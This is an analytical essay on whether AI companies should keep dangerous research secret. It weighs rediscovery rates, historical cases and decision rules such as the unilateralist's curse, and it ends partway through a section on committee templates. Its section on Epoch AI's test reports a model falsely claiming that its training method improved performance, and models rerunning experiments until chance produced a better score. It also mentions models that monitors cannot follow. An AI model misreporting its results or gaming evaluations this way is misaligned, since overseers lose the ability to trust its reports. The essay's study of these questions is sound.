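The rate of independent discovery also rises with an idea's importance. Hill and Stein (2021) found that proteins with more scientific potential attracted more competition and that teams finished them faster. According to New Things Under the Sun, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. The review concludes that several people will probably discover an idea whose importance is obvious beforehand, while an idea that proves important only in retrospect may not be rediscovered for a very long time. Better reasoning at lower cost is among the most obvious goals in AI, so a company should not apply the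 rate for an average protein to a technique that achieves it.

The management researcher Michaël Bikard collected multiples on a larger scale, calling them "idea twins". He describes his method in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. An algorithm looks for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, a sign that scientists credit both with the same discovery. It searched a database of 29.3 million papers and found 10,927 pairs. Bikard rated each pair's similarity by how often other papers cite the two together, how alike their texts are, how close together they appeared and whether a journal printed them back to back. The method misses papers with few citations, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of how common twins are. Bikard argues that researchers who live far apart have the same ideas because they share a scientific frontier and often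 a way of seeing the problem. Rival AI laboratories share both, and many of their staff have worked together.

However, research communities that stop communicating drift apart. New Things Under the Sun describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The titles of scientific papers on the two sides grew less alike with each year of the war. At the end of the Cold War, American mathematicians encountered decades of Soviet results they had not found themselves. One of them, Persi Diaconis, got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. AI companies that publish less may diverge in the same way, which would lengthen the delay that silence creates. But they are far less separated than those communities were as long as their engineers keep changing employers.

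### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Public-key cryptography is an unusual case in which both a secret discovery and an open one can be dated. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, which cryptographers had generally assumed was impossible. He couldn't say how to build such a system, and his colleagues failed to find a practical method for more than three years. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem and quickly solved it using the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Two months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different solution.

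Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's in November 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found RSA, which is essentially the same as Cocks's system. None of them knew about the British work, which GCHQ revealed only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Ellis's idea therefore stayed secret for almost seven years, Cocks's method for about three and a half, and Williamson's for just under three. The next 20 years of silence added no further delay. Few people outside governments were working on cryptography in the early 1970s, so n was small. A company with a dozen well-funded competitors shouldn't expect as long a delay.

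One case is also too little to estimate a rate from. Under the simple model, a single three-year wait is statistically compatible with an average wait of anywhere from about ten months to more than a century. The case is better evidence about which layer of information to protect. Ellis's colleagues knew that a solution was possible and still took nearly four years to find one. After Diffie and Hellman published the idea, outsiders produced a working system within months, most likely because publication brought in more people.

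### GPT-2 and o1

AI developers have had much less time. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers set during training), and said it would withhold the full version because people might misuse it. The company released the smallest version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's training code and data, but it had explained the design and shown what the model could do. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. That month two recent master's graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-sized copy and estimated that training it cost about $50,000. All of these groups could work from a published description, which is much easier than rediscovering the technique. Their success suggests that once a company reveals that a technique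 works and roughly how, withholding the rest delays others by months.

Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had announced earlier, in June 2019, that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and intended to release it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to. He doubted that GPT-2 itself was very dangerous, but he thought a later model might be, and he didn't want to weaken a norm of stopping to think before release. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original.

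Leahy's decision to hold back shows that not everyone who rediscovers an insight passes it on. If only a share q of them do, the expected wait for the insight to become public is 1/(n × r × q + m). With 20 groups, no leaks and half the finders keeping quiet, the wait doubles to two years. The longer wait offers less protection than it seems to, because a commercial rival may use the technique without disclosing it. A single finder can also end the wait by publishing, as Gokaslan and Cohen did two months after Leahy held back.

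OpenAI said less about o1, the reasoning model it previewed on 12 September 2024. It reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time spent on each answer, but it hid the raw chain of thought and published no training recipe. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of roughly equal ability, with a paper explaining how to train it. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar approach on the same day.

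Keeping the recipe secret gave OpenAI a lead of about four months over rivals who already knew that the approach worked. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The company also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so copying probably accounts for some of DeepSeek's speed. DeepSeek also had a head start, having published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024. If OpenAI had not released o1, rivals would have lacked the encouragement of knowing that the approach worked, but DeepSeek was already working in the same direction.

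### How close rivals are now

More recent evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same benchmark score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

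Other measures give somewhat different gaps. On its own index, the research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Private tests are harder to train for, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. Rivals seem to catch up faster now than they did with the first chatbots. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, and open models did not match it on the benchmarks of the research firm SemiAnalysis until July 2024.

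These gaps are a poor measure of rediscovery time. They start on the day a company releases a model, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A rival can also match a score without finding the same technique, or partly through distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

People disagree about how much of the catching up comes from distillation. The Chinese commentator She Zongming, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), reports that Moonshot attributed the gains of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to its own changes in architecture. She argues that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, which would be hard to explain by copying alone. Moonshot has an obvious interest in crediting its own work, but the architectural changes it names are real research, and they suggest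 that a company three months behind on benchmarks may be making discoveries of its own.

A shelved technique gives rivals no product to test or copy, so keeping it secret should usually delay them by more than three months, unless several of them are already close to finding it.

### AI models as rediscoverers

AI models may eventually make rediscovery easy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of this. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns by teaching itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper introducing it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to devise a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

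Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for how much its technique slowed training, and it seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, so the researchers had to check everything by hand.

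Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training also fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Current models struggle to turn a known idea into a working method, so for now the implementation details are worth protecting even when the idea is public.

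Two failed attempts shouldn't reassure a company much, though. Each cost only thousands of dollars, and a rival can run many more. A thousand attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, would add as much to the rate of rediscovery as the 20 groups in the first example. The rival would still have to pick out the one real success among the exaggerated reports. That is much easier when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, so a theorem is less likely to stay secret than an insight about training.

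AI also makes human researchers faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours trying to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If every rival's research accelerated that much, the 12 months in the first example would shrink to less than seven. This assumes a generous speed-up, because improving a script is a well-defined engineering task and finding a new architecture is not.

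Even so, estimates of r may now go out of date within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as well. A company that shelves a technique should redo its estimate whenever a much stronger model comes out.

### Signs that an insight is rare

An insight is more likely to be rare if hardly anybody was looking for it, or if the team came across it while working on something else. The same is true if its value became clear only after months of experiments that most groups would have abandoned, or if it depended on an unusual combination of skills or on a researcher whose ideas regularly surprise capable colleagues. It is also more likely to be rare if other teams in the company knew the goal and failed to reach it.

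The general idea of latent reasoning has few of these features, because researchers have been publishing designs since 2024 and its appeal is obvious. A particular trick that makes it work at scale might still be rare.

A company can revise its estimate of r as time passes. If the company that thought r was equally likely to be 1% or 9% for each of its 20 rivals sees no rediscovery for a year, it should raise its confidence in the lower rate from 50% to about 83%. This inference holds only if the company would find out about a rediscovery, and it wouldn't if the competitor also kept the technique secret.

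The company can also run a small experiment by giving the problem, without the solution, to several of its researchers who know nothing about the project, or to an AI model trained before the work began, much as Epoch AI did. Colleagues share tools and habits, so they are more likely than outsiders to find the same answer. If none of them does, that is fairly good evidence that few outsiders would. If two out of five find it within a month, the company should expect its rivals to find it soon.

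## Counting what secrecy costs

Secrecy keeps an insight from people who would have used it well. The most obvious drawback is duplicated work. If a company shelves latent reasoning and says nothing, other teams may spend months repeating its failed runs to reach the same point.

Secrecy makes errors harder to notice, because the people who might have caught them never see the work. A company may shelve a harmless technique because of a faulty test, or rely on a safety result that an outside reader would have recognized as wrong. The same problem arose in biology in 2013, when scientists withheld the gene sequence of a newly reported botulinum toxin.

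Safety research also slows when researchers can't build on each other's results or don't know which dangers to prepare for. The discoverers lose the recognition that Merton thought was all a scientist could claim for a discovery, and an organisation that publishes little may struggle to recruit.

Secrecy also causes harm later. While a technique sits unused, chips get cheaper and other methods improve, so the technique becomes more powerful without anyone working on it. AI researchers call this unused progress an overhang. When somebody finally uses the technique, the gains arrive all at once, and nobody has had a weaker version to practise on. If only one company has the technique, the sudden gain also concentrates power.

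### Secret patents in the Second World War

Economists have measured some of the harms of secrecy outside AI. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors who disobeyed could lose the patent, pay a fine or go to prison for up to two years. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945, so secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 by about two and a half years on average but hardly delayed those filed in 1945.

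Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate how longer secrecy affected later invention. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so he compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, and then compared early filings with late ones. Among firms without government research contracts, a secret patent filed in 1945 was about 13 percentage points more likely than one filed in 1940 to be cited by any later patent. Across all firms, the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference came mainly from inventions three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on work but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

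Firms also moved away from fields where their inventions had been made secret. Gross's estimates imply that a firm whose wartime patent applications in a field all became secret was roughly 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in each five-year period up to 1960 than a firm with almost no secret applications. Small firms reacted most strongly. The secrecy orders did achieve their purpose, since new technical terms from secret patents spread to other patents and to books only after 1945.

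Secrecy about a dangerous technique is meant to reduce follow-on work, so these lost citations would count as a harm only where the lost work would have been useful. The orders also took away patent rights and sales, which gave firms a reason to leave the field. A company that shelves its own technique may not have that reason. It is unclear whether the country as a whole invented less, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

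Gross found no detectable loss of citations for firms with government research contracts, which could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted partners. This is encouraging for selective disclosure, but those firms also had the government as a customer, so sharing may be only part of the explanation.

### Publishing patents sooner

A later change in American law tested the opposite policy, earlier disclosure. The patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years in 2000. Under a 1999 law, it began publishing most new applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate that the change would harm inventors.

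In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) compared each of 316,563 American patent applications from 1998 to 2003 with a European application for the same invention. The European office had always published applications at 18 months. After the American law changed, American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years, and the wait for follow-on citations fell by 25–29%. The most similar patents began to overlap less and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that less research was wasted on duplication. Listed companies also increased their research and development spending by 4% for each standard deviation of exposure to the law, where one standard deviation corresponds to publication about 16 months earlier.

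This is good evidence that even a year or two of secrecy makes people duplicate work. The estimates may be too low, because the European versions were already public. The effect on research spending is less likely to apply to AI. An inventor whose application became public could later claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention in the meantime, if the office granted the patent. But an AI company that publishes an unpatented training method gets nothing from rivals who adopt it.

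### When a whole field stops sharing

The First World War suddenly cut scientists off from much of their field. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, so the scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than boycotting it.

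Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on leading research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. The results held when the economists accounted for the intensity of the war and left out chemists, who did the most weapons work.

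Keeping one shelved technique secret would do far less damage than this. The 30% figure is more relevant to a future in which every leading AI company stops publishing. But the finding about the top 1% matters even for a single secret, because a technique powerful enough to frighten its inventors is probably frontier research.

### MIRI keeps its research private

None of these studies measures the errors that outside critics would have caught. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offers some evidence on those errors and on recruitment. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy was useful if only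 because it would generate data about its consequences.

Soares explained the policy in *2018 Update* (2018). MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people think clearly about AI and its goals, and it was hard to predict what else those concepts would make possible. They might turn out like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, or like probability theory, which was central to the development of machine learning. Soares also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that MIRI would be better able to decide later what to release.

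A less familiar reason was that openness inhibited the researchers. MIRI's staff reported that they shied away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussion would stay private. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and assess its dangers only if they wanted to publish it. Secrecy can therefore speed up research by people who would otherwise censor themselves.

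Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. It would also give less help to researchers elsewhere and have to put effort into keeping secrets. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's own research overall.

Secrecy did not visibly hurt MIRI's recruitment or funding at first. MIRI (2019) reported eight new research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, against a goal of around ten. A year later it said its funding was good and ran no winter fundraiser.

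In December 2020 Soares reported that the new research directions had "largely failed". MIRI (2020) explained that this meant neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in them to keep their main efforts there. By 2024 MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

It is hard to tell how much secrecy contributed to this, because ambitious theoretical research often fails and no comparable group did the same work in public. Secrecy also makes the failure less useful to others. Without the technical details, outsiders can't judge whether the ideas were hopeless, and someone may spend years trying them again.

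Thomas Kwa described the drawbacks of secrecy more specifically, based on a later and smaller project. He worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a team that Soares loosely mentored. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes the team as "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because the ideas were close to capabilities insights. Team members could share their own ideas but needed his approval to share his. Since they were there to learn his way of thinking, they often couldn't separate his ideas from their own without a long discussion, which discouraged them from sharing anything. When they did talk to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if they had talked sooner.

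Kwa's teammate Jeremy Gillen found the security rules basically reasonable and the mentoring very valuable, but agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and poor communication with Soares. Kwa's account is still good evidence that rules meant to keep ideas from capabilities researchers can also keep out criticism. Kwa suggested working in public until a team begins to produce impressive results and then going private. That makes sense for a team that expects slow progress, but it fails if the first impressive result is already dangerous.

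### The shortage of safety researchers

Some of Leake's critics think that hiding safety research nearly always does more harm than good, because so few people work on safety. Suppose that ten people work on capabilities for each one who works on safety, and that both groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full-time, the capabilities workforce would grow by only 10%. Published safety research helps capabilities only by accident, so its effect should be smaller still. If ending publication also halved the pace of safety research, safety would lose far more than it gained from slower capabilities research.

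This argument assumes that an hour of safety research helps capabilities no more than an hour of work aimed at capabilities. Opponents point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They think research on this method, done for safety, turned erratic text predictors into a widely useful product. The critics doubt that it made so much difference. The 50% loss to safety is also an assumption, and it would be far too high for a researcher who withholds one paper in ten.

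Leake treats the same imbalance as a reason for secrecy. Which side is right depends on the paper. A general way to train models faster would help ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, whereas a test for deception has few uses outside safety.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay from October 2023, adds that silence separates safety researchers from the people who build the strongest systems and most need their results. It also argues that learning to build an aligned general intelligence means learning something about how to build a general intelligence at all, so avoiding every topic that might help capabilities would rule out some of the most promising safety research.

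The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that people should weigh each case separately. If developers are bound to discover an idea on the way to general intelligence, Byrnes thinks keeping quiet is clearly right, since safety researchers can discuss it openly once somebody else publishes it. This is persuasive if researchers will still have enough time to prepare, which they may not if the defence takes years to build and the idea becomes public only shortly before companies use it.

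The shortage of safety researchers is a weak reason to publish a technique that a company has shelved. The company found the technique through capabilities research, so there is no reason to expect its effect on capabilities to be small. The shortage is a much better reason to publish any monitoring methods the company developed along the way.

### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

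In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) argued that sharing some information about capabilities makes AI safer even if it also speeds up AI development. He meant test tasks, results, accounts of what models do well or badly, and small improvements to agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. His list did not include methods for training the underlying models.

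Christiano argues, in part, that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they divide a task into steps that people can understand and judge. If agents work well, developers can also reach a given level of ability with weaker underlying models, which he considers less likely to become deceptive.

He also worried about an overhang. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models, and if they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements would pile up like "dry tinder". Once companies invested more in agents, agents would improve very quickly. Making some of those improvements early would leave fewer to make later, when AI was more dangerous.

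Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it down by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much to technical safety research once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the real dangers directly. If a one-day speed-up now slows AI by g days later, and a later day is worth w times as much, the speed-up does no net harm when g × w is at least 1. Christiano's guesses give 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is break-even. This fits his ambivalence about speeding up agents, though he strongly discouraged people from doing so as a way to improve safety.

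Christiano was much more confident about sharing information on what models can do. Companies that underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and governments respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. The people pushing progress fastest already know their models well, so they learn less from this information than outsiders do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing it are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI progress.

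Some people reply to the overhang argument that early progress builds momentum and speeds up later progress, which would make g negative. Later time may also be worth no more than present time if most useful policy research comes from a small group who would do the same amount anyway. Christiano points out that g averages zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. It is high only for neglected work, so the case for sharing improvements to agents weakens as companies invest more in them.

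Latent reasoning could create an overhang if it went unused while chips improved. But Christiano's safer path depends on reasoning steps that people can read, and publishing a method for latent reasoning would help developers abandon that path. His argument gives a company less reason to publish the method than to publish what its models can do when they reason in text, and perhaps to warn people what latent reasoning could add.

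### A break-even calculation for a lone researcher

Imagine a researcher who works alone and has an idea that would help both capabilities and safety. Silence would delay its spread by eight months, the average for 20 rival groups and one leak every two years. The other values are also invented for illustration:

- During those eight months, the published idea would speed up progress towards dangerous AI by 1%.
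- It would speed up safety research by 1% over the same period.
- Each day's delay in dangerous AI is worth two days of worldwide safety research, because it gives both safety researchers and governments an extra day to prepare.
- The researcher is one of 500 people in the safety field and does a quarter less useful work without outside criticism.

Eight months is about 240 days, so silence delays dangerous AI by 2.4 days, which is worth 4.8 days of safety research. But the field loses 2.4 days of safety research because it doesn't have the idea, and the researcher's own lost work adds 240 × 1/500 × 1/4, or 0.12 days. The total loss is about 2.5 days, less than the 4.8 days gained, so silence is the better choice. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives all values in days of worldwide safety research.

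| Change | Gain from silence | Cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 2.5 | Silence |
| Delay lasts 1 month | 0.6 | 0.3 | Silence |
| Idea speeds up safety research by 3% | 4.8 | 7.3 | Publish |
| Idea speeds up dangerous AI by only 0.25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | Publish |
| Idea has a 5% chance of working | 0.24 | 0.24 | Even |
| Half the speed-up comes back later, when each day is worth double | 0 | 2.5 | Publish |

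The length of the delay doesn't change whether publishing or secrecy is better, because the gains and losses both build up day by day. A longer delay only makes the choice matter more. The choice depends much more on how much the idea helps safety compared with how much it helps capabilities. With the other values unchanged, publishing becomes better once the idea speeds up safety research by just under 2%.

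For an untested idea, the researcher's loss is closer to the field's expected loss, because the researcher loses the benefit of criticism whether or not the idea works. If the idea has a 5% chance of success, the two losses are equal. Showing it to one or two trusted critics might recover most of the benefit of criticism with little risk of a leak.

The last row uses Christiano's guesses about agents, which cancel the whole gain from silence and are the hardest values to check. If a company had confirmed that a technique speeds up dangerous AI by 10% and safety research by 1%, silence would gain 48 days and lose about 2.5. The last row would then be the only change in the table that favours publishing.

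## Who should decide, and how to guard against self-serving reasons

Most of the inputs to a break-even calculation are guesses, and two colleagues with the same facts may guess differently. This matters a great deal when either could publish without asking the other. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that if any one of several people can act alone, the person who most overrates the benefits decides for everybody, so the act happens too often, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse.

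Suppose that publishing a finding would do one unit of net harm. Each person who knows the finding estimates the value of publishing it, with a random error that follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one unit. People publish if their estimate is positive, which takes an optimistic error of more than one unit. The chance of that, p, is about 16%. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them wrongly publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or 58% for five people and 82% for ten.

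Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The highest estimate determines whether the finding is revealed, and as the group grows, that estimate gets further from the truth even though the average gets closer.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists who had noticed the same thing may have done the same. When war broke out, he came to think that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by this account set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

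After a company shelves latent reasoning, the people who could act alone are the staff who know the method and anyone elsewhere who has found it, so each rediscovery adds to N. But people who share training and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes, so ten colleagues may amount to only two or three independent judges. That weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

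### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the excess. The most obvious way is to share data and reasoning until they agree. But they may not know who else has the finding, and they may be disagreeing about whether to tell more people at all. They may still disagree after a full discussion.

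A researcher who can't consult the others who know about a finding can still take their likely judgments into account. Bidders at an auction do this when they bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually the person who overvalued it most. A researcher tempted to publish should ask what the finding is probably worth if everyone else who knows about it has decided to keep quiet. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people should each publish only if they put the value above 0.54 units, and four people only if they put it above 1. If four people use that threshold instead of publishing whenever the value seems positive, the chance that a finding that does one unit of harm gets released falls from 50% to about 9%. A finding that does one unit of good still has a 94% chance of release.

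The third remedy is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means keeping one's own opinion but letting the group decide. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend letting the tallest person decide, but even that would remove the excess.

The table applies the same model to five people. It shows how often they would publish a finding that does one unit of harm, and how often they would suppress one that does one unit of good.

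| Rule | Harmful finding comes out | Useful finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can publish | 58% | Under 0.1% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| All five must agree to publish | Under 0.1% | 58% |

### When one refusal buries a warning

When everyone has to agree before a finding is shared, the most pessimistic person decides, and useful findings stay secret too often. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and compare it to the veto that each permanent member of the UN Security Council holds. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, makes the same point about people who can block an initiative on a group's behalf.

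Suppose a safety team wants to warn the public that monitors can no longer follow a certain kind of model. If the team's manager, the legal department and the chief executive must all approve, any one of them can block the warning. Each should then ask how likely they are to be wrong if everyone else thinks the warning should go out, which is the reverse of the question a lone publisher should ask. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust whoever holds the most extreme estimate, who may well be the person arguing for silence.

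A company still has a reason to lean towards silence about methods, since it can publish later but can't take a publication back. That reason is weaker for warnings, because delay can't be undone either. If a rival deploys an unmonitorable model in March, a warning in June comes too late for anyone to prepare beforehand. A company could reasonably require a unanimous vote to release a training recipe but only a majority to release a warning.

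According to *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, earlier studies had found unanimity a poor way to pool what members know, but it has another advantage when members face personal rewards or blame for how they vote. A majority rule lets each of them leave the unpopular vote to somebody else, while requiring unanimity spreads the responsibility equally. An executive who expects blame for a leak but no credit for a timely warning faces roughly these incentives.

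### Objections to deferring

Many advances that people now value came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down, which seems to count against the whole proposal. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this "embarrassing for our argumentation".

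They replied that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than the ones who did damage, or that the world may have been lucky. They also suggested that people may once have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference. If people are still that deferential, removing the curse would make things worse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a forum for AI and rationality, argues against a norm that discourages people from acting alone on new ideas. It says that such ideas are already hard to find, and that dissenters already lose funding, promotions and friends. The essay makes a partial exception for fields such as weapons technology, but holds that people there already understand the dangers and should base their arguments on specific harms. As a compromise, one commenter suggests thinking independently but acting together.

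This objection has some force inside an AI company, where an employee who publishes without permission may lose their job. The model's 58% is probably far too high for five such employees, but it is more realistic for five independent researchers who would each gain recognition by publishing first. In biosecurity, too much caution can be the larger problem. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post from the effective altruism community, describes a self-reinforcing reticence that drives people away from discussions they ought to have. It suggests a manual, a trusted person newcomers can ask, and a moderated private forum.

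Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI is all three. A published training method goes through nothing like a drug trial before its first use, so the original argument applies to it almost in full.

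It is also hard to decide who should get a vote. Most officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against leaking them, while the public might have voted in favour. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never became able to because they thought it dangerous. This would seriously distort a vote on AI, since a poll of the companies that can build latent reasoning at scale would exclude those that decided early on not to try.

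Unlike the later version, the 2013 version warns that the principle also helps groups that are already powerful, such as a criminal cartel, hold together. If a few leading AI companies agreed on what to withhold, they would get better at coordinating and might use that ability against customers or regulators as well as to reduce danger. Including an outside member with no stake in the companies would make such an agreement easier to trust.

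### Conjecture's internal rules

The AI safety startup Conjecture published its internal secrecy policy in 2022. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had held back his copy of GPT-2 three years earlier. The policy covered insights that would speed up work on artificial general intelligence and explicitly excluded information that was merely bad for the company's reputation. Conjecture assumed that secrets are more likely to leak as more people learn them. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, there is only a 21% chance that they all do.

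The procedure worked as follows:

1. When a project began, its leader and an "infohazard coordinator", initially Leahy, discussed what it covered, where the information already existed and who needed to know. They classed it as secret (only for named people), private (only for named groups) or public. Anyone could ask for secrecy, and Leahy had to justify a refusal.
2. Each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and which details they could share more widely.
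3. To bring someone new into a secret, a member spoke to the project leader and gave the other members a chance to object. Leahy settled any objection. He could also veto a newcomer whom everyone else had accepted, but only if he knew something relevant that he couldn't tell them.
4. Moving a project from secret to private took the agreement of every member and the coordinator. Making a private project public took the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.
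5. Anyone who deliberately broke the rules would be dismissed, including senior leaders. Leahy judged whether a breach was deliberate, and a colleague would do so if Leahy was the suspect.

The company planned to review the rules every quarter.

These rules made it much easier to start a secret than to end one. Under the simple model, a team of five and the coordinator would block a useful disclosure about 65% of the time, because any of the six could refuse. That may be acceptable for protecting a training method, but it would be a bad rule for a warning. The policy could easily have covered a warning, since it counted even the company's interest in a known technique as dangerous information.

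The policy's guidance on honesty was less consistent. Staff who were asked directly were to admit that they followed secrecy rules and explain why. But an accompanying list of tips advised them to avoid implying that dangerous secrets existed, and to talk about other work instead. An employee who changes the subject skilfully can leave the listener believing there is nothing to hide.

Conjecture was also still looking for its trusted outsiders when it published the policy, and it expected to revise the guidelines after a few months of use. The published rules are therefore good evidence of what a small company thought workable, but not of whether they prevented leaks or led to better decisions.

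### A named committee and a public log

At Conjecture, the chief executive settled most disputes, so the person with the greatest interest in the company's success had the most say over its secrets. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes giving the decision to a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and an outside expert in the field. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Claims used to justify deployment would go to a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical research on people.

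The committee fills in and signs a five-part template. If any part is missing, that is a reason to refuse permission for secrecy. For the latent-reasoning project, a completed template might read like this:

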